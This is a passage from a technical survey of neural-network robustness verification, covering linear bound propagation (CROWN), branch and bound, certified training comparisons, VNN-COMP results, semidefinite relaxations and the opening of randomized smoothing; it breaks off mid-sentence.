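The toy network's interval bound is loose because the intervals discard the connection between each neuron and $x_2$. A linear bound keeps it. For a ReLU whose input $t$ ranges over $[l, u]$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive,

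$$\alpha t \;\leq\; \mathrm{ReLU}(t) \;\leq\; \frac{u\,(t - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Together with the lower limits 0 and $t$, it encloses a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph. A ReLU whose input never changes sign needs no relaxation, because its output is either always zero or always equal to its input.

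In the toy network both inputs range over [−2, 2], so the upper line is $t/2 + 1$. Adding the two neurons gives

$$f \leq \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 = x_1 + 2 \leq 3.$$

The two $x_2$ terms cancel, so the bound falls from 4 to 3. The margin $3.5 - f$ is now at least 0.5, which is enough to certify robustness where IBP could not.

One can optimise over all the triangles at once with a linear program, but this is slow on a large network. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), gets a bound by substitution alone. It works backwards from the margin:

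1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's neurons.
2. Replace each neuron by a line in its input. To bound the margin from below, use the lower line where the neuron's coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative.
3. Replace each of those inputs by its formula in terms of the layer before, collect terms, and repeat until only pixels remain.
4. The result is a linear function $a \cdot x' + d$ of the altered image $x'$. Over an L-infinity ball around $x$, its minimum is $a \cdot x + d - \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|$.

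For the toy margin, both coefficients are −1, so the substitution yields $1.5 - x_1$ and a minimum of 0.5. Terms cancel at every layer in step 3, which makes the result tighter than interval bounds. CROWN also needs limits $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron. To get good ones, it runs a similar backward pass for each neuron, so it takes much more computation than IBP.

The choice of slope $\alpha$ can considerably affect how tight the bound is. For a lower bound on the toy function, $\alpha = 0$ gives $f \geq 0$, which is exact, while $\alpha = 1$ gives only $f \geq 2x_1 \geq -2$. A refinement called α-CROWN treats the slopes as variables and improves them by gradient ascent. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any time without losing soundness.

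### The convex relaxation barrier

No choice of slopes lowers the toy bound below 3. At $x = (1, 0)$ both neurons have input 1, and the triangle allows each to output 1.5, although the true output is 1. The triangle is the smallest convex set for a single neuron, so any method that relaxes each neuron separately to a convex set must allow both outputs to be 1.5 at once.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They showed that CROWN and many other verifiers of the time fit one framework, and that the triangle linear program gives the best possible bound within it for ReLU networks. They then solved the program exactly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using more than 22 CPU-years. The optimal bounds did not close much of the gap between the faster verifiers and PGD. Some of that gap may have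 come from weakness in the attack, but the experiment suggested that tighter linear bounds on individual neurons were unlikely to be enough.

Training cannot always make the triangle relaxation's bounds exact. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller et al., 2024) proves that for some simple functions of several inputs, no ReLU network that computes the function gets exact bounds from this relaxation.

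A tighter bound has to relate neurons to each other. For the toy network, $h_1 + h_2 \leq 2$ holds for every input, and adding that inequality to the linear program would make the bound exact. Such inequalities are called cutting planes, and verifiers that add them have to find useful ones among a vast number. A semidefinite relaxation, which also constrains products of pairs of values, lowers the toy bound to about 2.41.

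### Branch and bound

The other way past the barrier is to split neurons into cases. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the usual loop in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*. A fast, incomplete verifier bounds the whole problem. If the bound is negative, the verifier also returns the input that looks worst under the relaxation, and the program runs the real network on it. If the network misclassifies that input, robustness is disproved. Otherwise, the program picks a ReLU, splits the problem into one subproblem where it is on and one where it is off, and bounds each.

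Suppose the toy margin is $2.5 - f$. Its true minimum is 0.5, but the triangle bound is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. The apparent worst case is at $x_1 = 1$, where the real margin is 0.5, so this is a false alarm. Splitting proceeds as follows:

| Case | Bound on $f$ | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| No split | $x_1 + 2 \leq 3$ | −0.5 |
| $h_1$ off | $(x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1 \leq 2$ | 0.5, certified |
| $h_1$ on | $(x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1 \leq 3$ | −0.5 |
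| $h_1$ on, $h_2$ off | $x_1 + x_2 \leq 2$ | 0.5, certified |
| $h_1$ on, $h_2$ on | $2x_1 \leq 2$ | 0.5, certified |

Splitting on $h_1$ settles one of the two subproblems but does not improve the bound in the other, which needs a second split. Even this two-neuron network therefore requires computing five bounds. Verifiers can handle larger networks because many neurons never switch within the perturbation set and many subproblems need no further splitting.

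The order of the search also matters, mainly when there is an error to find. Fukuda and colleagues first visit the subproblems that look most likely to contain one. Across 552 problems, their method was up to 15.2 times faster than existing verifiers on MNIST and up to 24.7 times faster on CIFAR-10. For a robust image, the program must still work through every subproblem it cannot certify immediately.

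The leading tool of this type is α,β-CROWN, which runs thousands of bound computations in parallel on graphics processors. The β in its name is a multiplier on the condition that defines a case. If that condition is $s(x) \geq 0$, then for any $\beta \geq 0$ the maximum of $f(x) + \beta s(x)$ over the whole box is an upper bound on $f$ within the case. The tool can therefore keep using fast backward substitution and adjust β by gradient steps along with the slopes. It also adds cutting planes.

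### Looser training, tighter verification

Training on a tighter relaxation than intervals mostly gives worse networks. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the final bound, beats IBP by about one point of certified accuracy at 2/255 but loses by almost three at 8/255. They cite work that attributes the worse results to the loss surface, which is less smooth for tighter relaxations and changes abruptly with the weights, making the gradient harder to follow than with intervals.

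The more successful methods since 2023 keep the intervals and apply them less strictly:

- **SABR** runs PGD to find a damaging image, and then propagates only a small box around that image.
- **TAPS** propagates intervals through the early layers and runs PGD on the later ones, so that an overestimate and an underestimate partly cancel.
- **MTL-IBP** minimises a weighted average, $(1-\tau)L_{\mathrm{adv}} + \tau L_{\mathrm{ver}}$, of the loss on PGD images and the interval loss.

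None of these losses is guaranteed to be above the worst case, so a low training loss proves nothing. The certificates come from a complete verifier that runs after training. Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network with each method and tuned the settings systematically. Their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, are:

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Under attack, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Under attack, 8/255 |
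|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67 | about 0 | 72.41 | 78.71 | about 0 | 35.93 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 57.28 | 48.25 | 32.59 | 32.77 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 65.56 | 52.71 | 35.34 | 36.11 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 61.27 | 62.62 | 49.96 | 35.25 | 35.69 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 |

The zeros for PGD reflect the limits of the verifier. It certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, although the network withstood attack on 72% of the test set at the smaller radius. For the other networks, certified accuracy is close to accuracy under attack. At 8/255 the two differ by less than one point, so a better verifier could add almost nothing. The networks themselves limit certified accuracy to about 35% at that radius. EDAC, a more recent form of adversarial training, reached 42.48%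 accuracy under attack at the same radius, with a clean accuracy of 78.95%, so the same architecture seems capable of better results than certified training achieves.

At 2/255 the newer methods are clearly better than IBP because they allow loose interval bounds, contrary to the original idea of making them tight. Mao and colleagues used a local linear approximation of the network to measure the ratio of the best possible bound's radius to the interval bound's radius. At small perturbation radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had ratios close to zero, meaning very loose interval bounds. Branch and bound provides the precision for these networks, which leaves more of their capacity for the task. Networks trained for larger radii had much tighter interval bounds.

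At a radius of 0.3, 452 of the 10,000 MNIST test images had no certificate from any of six certified networks. If the networks failed independently, there would be almost no such images. Combining these networks would not help much with them.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Published comparisons have often exaggerated progress, partly because researchers tuned new methods harder than old ones. Mao and colleagues raised IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 from the published 52.85% to 55.99%, mainly by tuning it and correcting how the software computed normalisation statistics. Kaulen and colleagues gave IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP the same budget of 300 training trials per benchmark, and compared each method's full range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy rather than a single network. At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP gave the best trade-offs. At 8/255, all four methods produced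 some of the best networks, and plain IBP was among the leaders when clean accuracy had priority. They conclude that progress at the larger radius has been marginal since IBP training began.

Kaulen and colleagues also found that most of the field's numbers are biased because researchers commonly choose their settings using test-set results. When the team chose settings using held-out training images instead, the trade-offs were worse in every comparison.

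The newest figures come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark built from networks trained with MTL-IBP. Before the contest, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images:

| Radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
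|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Seven-layer | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Seven-layer, wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Seven-layer | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Seven-layer, wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 2/255 the wider network has the lower certified accuracy, but it could still be more robust. If all its unsettled images were robust, its accuracy under the worst attack would be 74.61%, against at most 72.62% for the narrower network. Verification time is now a real constraint at this radius. These figures may also be slightly too high, since the networks come from the same training library and line of work as the study by Kaulen and colleagues, which followed the custom of tuning on the test set in its main experiments.

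The 66.04% is the highest certified accuracy at 2/255 in these comparisons. At 8/255, SortNet, a different design published in 2022, does better than any interval-based method. The output of each SortNet neuron can never change by more than the largest change in its inputs. No score can therefore move by more than $\varepsilon$, so a margin above $2\varepsilon$ certifies the prediction. SortNet's reported certified accuracy at 8/255 is about 40%, with a clean accuracy of about 55%, but its certified accuracy at 2/255 is only about 57%.

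Verifiers have improved more steadily than the networks. The 45 collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017 now form a standard benchmark of 186 problems. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN won that year, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, was written over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

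The 2026 contest also allows a direct test of what splitting adds. An entry called SuperSimple ran PGD, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stopped without splitting if these failed. On the main track's 3,373 problems it produced 544 proofs, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. On 60 problems drawn from the certified CIFAR-10 networks above and similar ones for Tiny ImageNet, it found 11 errors and proved no images robust. Ladner and colleagues had deliberately included many hard cases in that set. α,β-CROWN also found 11 errors and proved 27 images robust, leaving 22 problems unsettled.

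The competition's organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, because an unsound verifier is worse than a slow one. On the main track, they counted one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT. These totals include cases where a tool claimed that a counterexample existed but failed to produce it, so they overstate how often a tool certified a vulnerable input. They are still a reason to want proofs that a separate program can check, which the organisers name as a long-term goal.

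## Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation constrains the products of pairs of values, so it keeps some of the dependencies between neurons that the triangle relaxation leaves out. It can certify many images on adversarially trained networks for which linear bounds certify almost none. But the number of products grows with the square of the number of neurons, and much of the research since 2018 has focused on reducing the computation they require.

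### From a ReLU to a matrix

For two numbers $z$ and $u$, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ holds exactly when

$$z \geq 0, \qquad z \geq u, \qquad z(z - u) = 0.$$

The equation forces $z$ to equal either 0 or $u$, and the two inequalities make it the larger of the two. The limits on a pixel can also be written as a quadratic condition, since $l \leq x \leq u$ is equivalent to $(x - l)(x - u) \leq 0$. The whole verification problem then consists of linear and quadratic conditions.

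Let $v$ be the vector containing the number 1, the inputs and the neurons, and let $P = vv^\top$ be the matrix of all products of pairs of its entries. For the toy network of the previous section, with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the vector is $v = (1, x_1, x_2, h_1, h_2)$ and $P$ is a $5 \times 5$ matrix. The first row contains the values themselves and the other rows contain products. Every condition is linear in the entries of $P$. For example, the condition $h_1^2 = h_1 x_1 + h_1 x_2$ makes one entry equal to the sum of two others.

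The only difficult condition left is that $P$ must equal $vv^\top$ for some vector $v$. Such a matrix has rank one, so every row is a multiple of the first. The relaxation drops this condition and requires only that $P$ be positive semidefinite, which means $a^\top P a \geq 0$ for every vector $a$. Every matrix of the form $vv^\top$ satisfies this requirement, because $a^\top vv^\top a = (a \cdot v)^2$. A relaxed $P$ may not correspond to any input, but it still gives a nonnegative value to the square of every linear combination of the network's values.

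A semidefinite program maximises a linear function over positive semidefinite matrices, which form a convex set, under linear constraints. Standard software can solve it in polynomial time. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) proposed a semidefinite relaxation for ReLU networks of any depth. It accepts any perturbation set described by linear and quadratic constraints, including an occlusion with arbitrary content at one fixed position, but the experiments on image classifiers below all use L-infinity or L2 balls.

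### The toy network again

With both inputs between −1 and 1, the true maximum of $f = h_1 + h_2$ is 2, and the triangle relaxation gives 3. To find the semidefinite bound, write $u_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $u_2 = x_1 - x_2$ for the inputs of the two ReLUs. The condition $h_j^2 = h_j u_j$ is the same as $(h_j - u_j/2)^2 = u_j^2/4$, so $h_j \leq (u_j + |u_j|)/2$. Adding the two neurons gives

$$f \leq x_1 + \frac{|u_1| + |u_2|}{2}.$$

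The two ReLU inputs also satisfy

$$u_1^2 + u_2^2 = 2x_1^2 + 2x_2^2 \leq 4,$$

so $|u_1| + |u_2|$ is at most $2\sqrt{2}$, and $f \leq 1 + \sqrt{2} \approx 2.41$. The argument uses only squares and products of pairs, so it also holds for the relaxed matrix. The relation it retains is that $u_1$ and $u_2$ cannot both be close to ±2. The triangles are built from the separate ranges of $u_1$ and $u_2$, and ignore it. For a classifier with margin $2.5 - f$, the semidefinite bound is about 0.09, enough for a certificate without the splitting that the triangle bound needed.

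The relaxation cannot give a bound below 2.41, because one matrix it allows reaches that value. The matrix has entries of 1 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ and 1 for $x_2^2$, which no real $x_2$ can produce. Every positive semidefinite matrix is a table of inner products between vectors. Here, a unit vector $e$ represents the number 1, and each other quantity is represented by a vector whose component along $e$ is its value. The matrix has rank one only if all these vectors lie on one line. This matrix does not, because the vector for $x_2$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $e$.

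For a single ReLU, the semidefinite bound can be looser than the triangle. If the input ranges from −1 to 3, then at an input of 0 the triangle allows an output of up to 0.75 and the semidefinite relaxation up to about 0.87. The semidefinite relaxation improves on the triangle only when several neurons share inputs, but the gain can then be large. Raghunathan and colleagues considered a layer of $m$ neurons with $d$ inputs between −1 and 1 and random weights of ±1, and bounded the sum of the neurons. The linear bound is at least $md/2$. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times $m\sqrt{d} + d\sqrt{m}$. If $m = d$, the ratio of the linear bound to the semidefinite bound therefore grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.

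### A bound trained jointly with the network

An earlier paper by the same team used semidefinite programming differently. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, bounded how fast the difference between two scores can change, for networks with one hidden layer. Let that difference be $v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, where $v$ now holds the output weights of one class minus those of the other. Within an L-infinity ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the difference can change by at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest sum of absolute values in its gradient. If $s$ records which neurons are on (1) or off (0), the gradient is $W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s$, so the change is at most

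$$\varepsilon \max_{s \in [0,1]^m,\; t \in [-1,1]^d} t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s.$$

The vector $t$ supplies the signs that turn the gradient's entries into absolute values. The maximum covers all patterns $s$, including those that no image in the ball produces. This problem closely resembles MAXCUT, an NP-hard problem about dividing a graph into two parts. Goemans and Williamson found a good semidefinite relaxation for MAXCUT in 1995, and Raghunathan and colleagues used the same kind of relaxation. On the toy network, their bound is also $1 + \sqrt{2}$.

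The bound depends on the weights but not on the image, so solving one semidefinite program for each of the 45 pairs of digits gives the bounds for every MNIST image. Each program takes about ten minutes. An image is certified if each of its score differences is larger than the corresponding bound.

Solving 45 such programs at every training step would be too slow, so the team used duality. Each maximisation has a dual minimisation problem, and any choice of the dual variables gives a valid upper bound on the maximum. Training adjusts these variables together with the network's weights, and the main computation is finding the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. This provides a valid certificate throughout training without solving any program exactly.

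The resulting MNIST network had 500 hidden neurons and an error of 4.2% on clean images. At an L-infinity radius of 0.1, its certified error (100% minus the certified accuracy) was 35%, and its error under PGD was about 15%. An adversarially trained network of the same shape had an error of about 11% under PGD, but the semidefinite bound on its error was far higher. Joint training thus produced a network on which the bound worked better, much as IBP training does for interval bounds.

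### Certifying networks trained for something else

The relaxation for deeper networks needs no special training. Its matrix contains the neurons of every layer, and interval bounds give a lower and an upper limit for each hidden neuron. These limits enter as quadratic constraints. Without them, the certified error in the experiments rose above 90%.

Raghunathan and colleagues tested three MNIST networks at a radius of 0.1, on 1,000 test images. The first was the jointly trained network just described. The second also had 500 hidden neurons, but Wong and Kolter had trained it on a linear-programming bound. The third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and ordinary adversarial training. The figures are error rates, so lower is better:

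| Method | Trained on the gradient bound | Trained on the linear bound | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear program | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient bound | 35% | 93% | Not applicable |

The linear and gradient bounds work only on networks trained for them. The semidefinite relaxation works on all three networks, and it is tighter than each of the other bounds even on the network trained for that bound. For the adversarially trained network, 9% of the images were neither certified nor successfully attacked. Many of these are probably close to the boundary between classes, since the average margin after the PGD attack was 1.2 on images without a certificate and 4.5 on images with one.

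These are small networks trained on an easy dataset. The semidefinite computation took about 25 minutes on average on a four-core processor, compared with five minutes for the linear program. The team could not apply the method to convolutional networks with the solvers available at the time.

### The cost, and how to avoid storing the matrix

If a network has $n$ values, counting both pixels and neurons, $P$ has about $n^2$ entries. An MNIST network with 784 pixels and just 200 ReLUs therefore needs a matrix of nearly a million entries. Interior-point methods, the standard solvers, need memory that grows as $n^4$ and time that can grow as $n^6$. For 10,000 neurons, they would need about 10 petabytes of memory, according to *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham et al., 2020).

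Their solver, SDP-FO, never stores the matrix. It gives each condition a multiplier that penalises violations. Any non-negative multipliers yield a valid bound, which depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a large matrix. The Lanczos algorithm estimates this eigenvalue by multiplying the matrix by a series of vectors, and each multiplication takes about as much work as a forward and a backward pass through the network. SDP-FO then improves the multipliers by gradient steps. It can stop at any time, and its memory use grows only linearly with $n$. Because the Lanczos result is approximate, SDP-FO computes the eigenvalue by an exact method before it issues a certificate.

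Dathathri and colleagues tested SDP-FO on networks trained without any regard to verification. The smaller convolutional network had about 10,000 neurons and 200,000 parameters, and the larger had about 20,000 neurons and two million parameters. These are some of their results on 500 test images:

| Network | Dataset and L-infinity radius | Accuracy under PGD | Certified, SDP-FO | Certified, linear program |
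|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, about 1,000 neurons | MNIST, 0.1 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
| Smaller convolutional | MNIST, 0.1 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| Smaller convolutional | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| Larger convolutional | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

The fully connected network is the adversarially trained one from the previous table. Its certified accuracy rose from 82% to 91%, largely because CROWN bounded the hidden neurons more tightly than interval arithmetic had.

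On one graphics processor, each problem took up to 15 minutes for the fully connected networks and up to three hours for the convolutional ones. The bounds also became looser as the networks grew. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, almost half of the images that withstood PGD had no certificate, and Dathathri and colleagues found a wider gap in preliminary tests on bigger networks. Memory was therefore no longer the main obstacle. The highest certified accuracy on any of their CIFAR-10 networks was 47.8%, below the 55.99% that Mao and colleagues later reached at the same radius with plain IBP training.

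Another way to save memory is to write the matrix as $P = UU^\top$, where $U$ has only $r$ columns. This makes $P$ positive semidefinite automatically and reduces the number of variables from about $n^2$ to $nr$. With $r = 1$ the problem is exact, and the relaxation becomes looser as $r$ rises, until the rank limit no longer matters. The problem in $U$ is not convex, so an optimiser may stop at a point that is not the true worst case, and the value there does not certify robustness. Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, solved this by computing the certificate from the multipliers, which give a valid bound whatever point the optimiser reached. They also proved that, under a mild condition, the multipliers can be used either to confirm that the point is a global optimum or to find a direction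 in which to continue.

With $r$ no larger than 10, they examined adversarially trained models that Salman and colleagues had used to demonstrate the convex relaxation barrier. In their main example, a model had 77.4% accuracy under an L2 attack, and their method gave a certified accuracy of 76.2%. Linear relaxations gave 20.9%, and α,β-CROWN reached 67.2% before it ran out of time. This is good evidence that the barrier is caused by linear relaxations and not by the network. But the test used L2 perturbations, which put linear methods at a particular disadvantage.

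### L2 changes: LipSDP and SDP-CROWN

Linear bound propagation starts from a box, so it handles an L2 ball of radius $\rho$ by enclosing it in one. The box's corners are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, where $n$ is now the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 55.

One alternative is to use a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that a change of L2 size $\rho$ in the image never changes a score difference by more than $L\rho$. A prediction is safe if every score difference exceeds its own $L\rho$. The simplest way to find a valid $L$ is to multiply together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. The result is usually larger than necessary, because the direction that one layer stretches most may not be the direction that the next one stretches most. LipSDP (Fazlyab et al., 2019) uses a semidefinite program to find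 a smaller $L$ for several layers at once. The constant holds for the whole input space, so one computation serves all images, but the network may be much less sensitive near a particular image than the constant implies.

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead corrects the linear bounds. It keeps the slopes that bound propagation finds for the box and uses a small semidefinite problem to recompute the constant term for the ball. The solution to this problem is a formula with only one extra parameter per layer to optimise.

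The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ has a maximum of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ on the disc $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \leq 1$. The linear upper bounds on the two ReLUs over the enclosing box add up to $(x_1 + x_2)/2 + 1$, which reaches about 1.71 on the disc. SDP-CROWN lowers the constant from 1 to $\sqrt{2}/2$, which brings the bound's maximum on the disc down to exactly $\sqrt{2}$. For a layer of $n$ ReLUs and a ball centred at zero, the constant can fall by a factor of up to $\sqrt{n}$.

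The table gives some of the certified accuracies, in per cent, that Chiu and colleagues measured on 200 images per network. β-CROWN is bound propagation with splitting, and the "layer product" is the simplest Lipschitz constant. A dash means the computation took too long.

| Network and L2 radius | Under PGD | SDP-CROWN | β-CROWN | Layer product | LipSDP | Low-rank semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
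| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 54 | 32.5 | 36 | 29 | 30.5 | 53 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.3 | 84.5 | 81.5 | 16 | 77.5 | 78.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A, 24/255 | 55.5 | 49 | 20 | 39 | 39 | – |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 8/255 | 72.5 | 63.5 | 5 | 47.5 | – | – |

On the last network, which has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image and β-CROWN took 289. LipSDP took 1.7 hours for the CNN-A network and certified no more images there than the layer product did. That comparison is somewhat unfair to LipSDP, since Chiu and colleagues had retrained all the networks to keep the layer product small.

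On the small fully connected network, the low-rank method certified 53% of the images, nearly all that withstood PGD, but took about 18 minutes per image, compared with 2.5 seconds for SDP-CROWN. SDP-CROWN is therefore looser than a full semidefinite relaxation, and on this network it did slightly worse than splitting. The CIFAR-10 radii are also small. An L2 radius of 8/255 lets an attacker change one of an image's 3,072 numbers by 0.031, or all of them by less than 0.0006 each, so the 63.5% is not comparable with certified accuracies at an L-infinity radius of 8/255.

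### When the relaxation is exact

If the best relaxed matrix has rank one, it describes a real input and the bound is exact. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studied when this happens for an attacker who seeks the smallest L2 change to the input that brings the last hidden layer's output within a distance $\rho$ of a chosen target. For one hidden layer, the relaxation is exact if $\rho$ is large enough that no change is needed, or if $\rho$ is small compared with the target and the starting point is not too far away. For several hidden layers, it is usually loose.

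Even a single neuron shows that the relaxation can be loose in between. If the neuron's input is −1 and its output must come within $\rho = 0.75$ of 1, the output has to reach 0.25, so the input must rise by 1.25. The lower bound on this rise is only about 1.15, because the relaxation lets the input's vector turn away from $e$. For this neuron and target, the relaxation is loose whenever $\rho$ is at least 0.5 and below 1. Ordinary certification corresponds to the limit in which both $\rho$ and the distance to the target become infinite, so Zhang's theorem does not make the usual certificates exact, even for one hidden layer.

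Extra conditions can remove many of the false solutions. For every real input, $h_1 - u_1$ and $h_2 - u_2$ are both at least zero, so their product is too. In the toy matrix that reaches 2.41, this product is about −0.21. Requiring it to be non-negative excludes that matrix and lowers the bound. The doubly non-negative relaxation applies this idea throughout by splitting each quantity into non-negative parts and requiring every entry of the matrix to be non-negative. Brown and colleagues showed in 2022 that a still stronger condition, $P = BB^\top$ with no negative entries in $B$, makes the problem exact, but even checking whether a given matrix meets that condition is NP-hard.

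Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, combined the doubly non-negative relaxation with a two-column factor $U$. They tested it on random-weight networks with two inputs and a few neurons per layer. The relaxation was exact in all but two cases, and the two-column method found its optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the network's shape. The extra conditions complicate the certificate, because many sets of multipliers now fit the same solution and only some prove that it is optimal. *(DNN)^2* finds a suitable set by solving another semidefinite program as large as the original, which for now removes the saving in computation. The paper leaves open whether the relaxation stays exact on larger, trained networks.

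*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) concerns the exactness of a higher-order relaxation for networks with one layer of ReLUs. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) aims to scale to datasets with many classes.

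## Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns a network into a classifier that can be certified. The classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. If one class leads by a large enough margin, no small change to the image can alter the answer. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internals, so the method works for networks of any size, and it produced the first certificates on ImageNet. However, each certificate takes thousands of runs of the network and has a small probability of being wrong.

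### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let $f$ be the base classifier, which can be any function from images to classes. The smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\eta$ adds an independent Gaussian value with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the image. Suppose $f$ gives the most likely class to noisy copies of $x$ with probability $p_A$, and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ then gives the same answer on every image whose L2 distance from $x$ is less than

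$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.05$, the radius is about 0.73. The theorem also holds with a lower bound in place of $p_A$ and an upper bound in place of $p_B$, so it can be used when $p_A$ and $p_B$ can only be estimated by sampling.

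### Why no base classifier can do worse

The proof is easiest with two classes. Then $p_B = 1 - p_A$, and the radius simplifies to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The noisy copies of $x$ form a Gaussian cloud centred on $x$. An attacker who adds a perturbation $\delta$ moves the centre to $x + \delta$. All the certifier knows about $f$ is that it labels a share $p_A$ of the old cloud correctly, so the certifier has to consider the $f$ that meets this condition and does worst on the new cloud. The region that this $f$ labels correctly must contain probability $p_A$ under the old cloud and as little as possible under the new one. It should therefore consist of the points where the new density is lowest relative to the old. Statisticians know this as the Neyman-Pearson argument, which they use to find the best test between two hypotheses. At a point $z$, the ratio of the new density to the old is

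$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (z - x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst $f$ therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$, and errs on everything beyond it. Once the cloud has moved by $\|\delta\|$ towards the boundary, the share still labelled correctly is

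$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is above one half exactly when $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the boundary is 0.64 away. A perturbation of size 0.5 can lower the correct share from 90% to 61% but no further, and it takes one of size 0.64 to reach 50%.

The bound is tight because the worst case is a possible classifier. Cohen and colleagues showed that for every perturbation longer than $R$, there is a base classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ whose smoothed version changes its prediction. A real network's decision boundary is unlikely to be flat and perpendicular to the attack, so $g$ may well be robust beyond $R$, but $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone are not enough to prove it.

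The first guarantee of this kind came from research on privacy. Differential privacy limits how much a change to one record in a database can alter the distribution of a randomised computation's output. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. With privacy parameters $a$ and $b$, an allowed change multiplies a class's expected score by at most $e^a$ and adds at most $b$. The attack may lower the top score and raise a rival's, so the prediction is safe if

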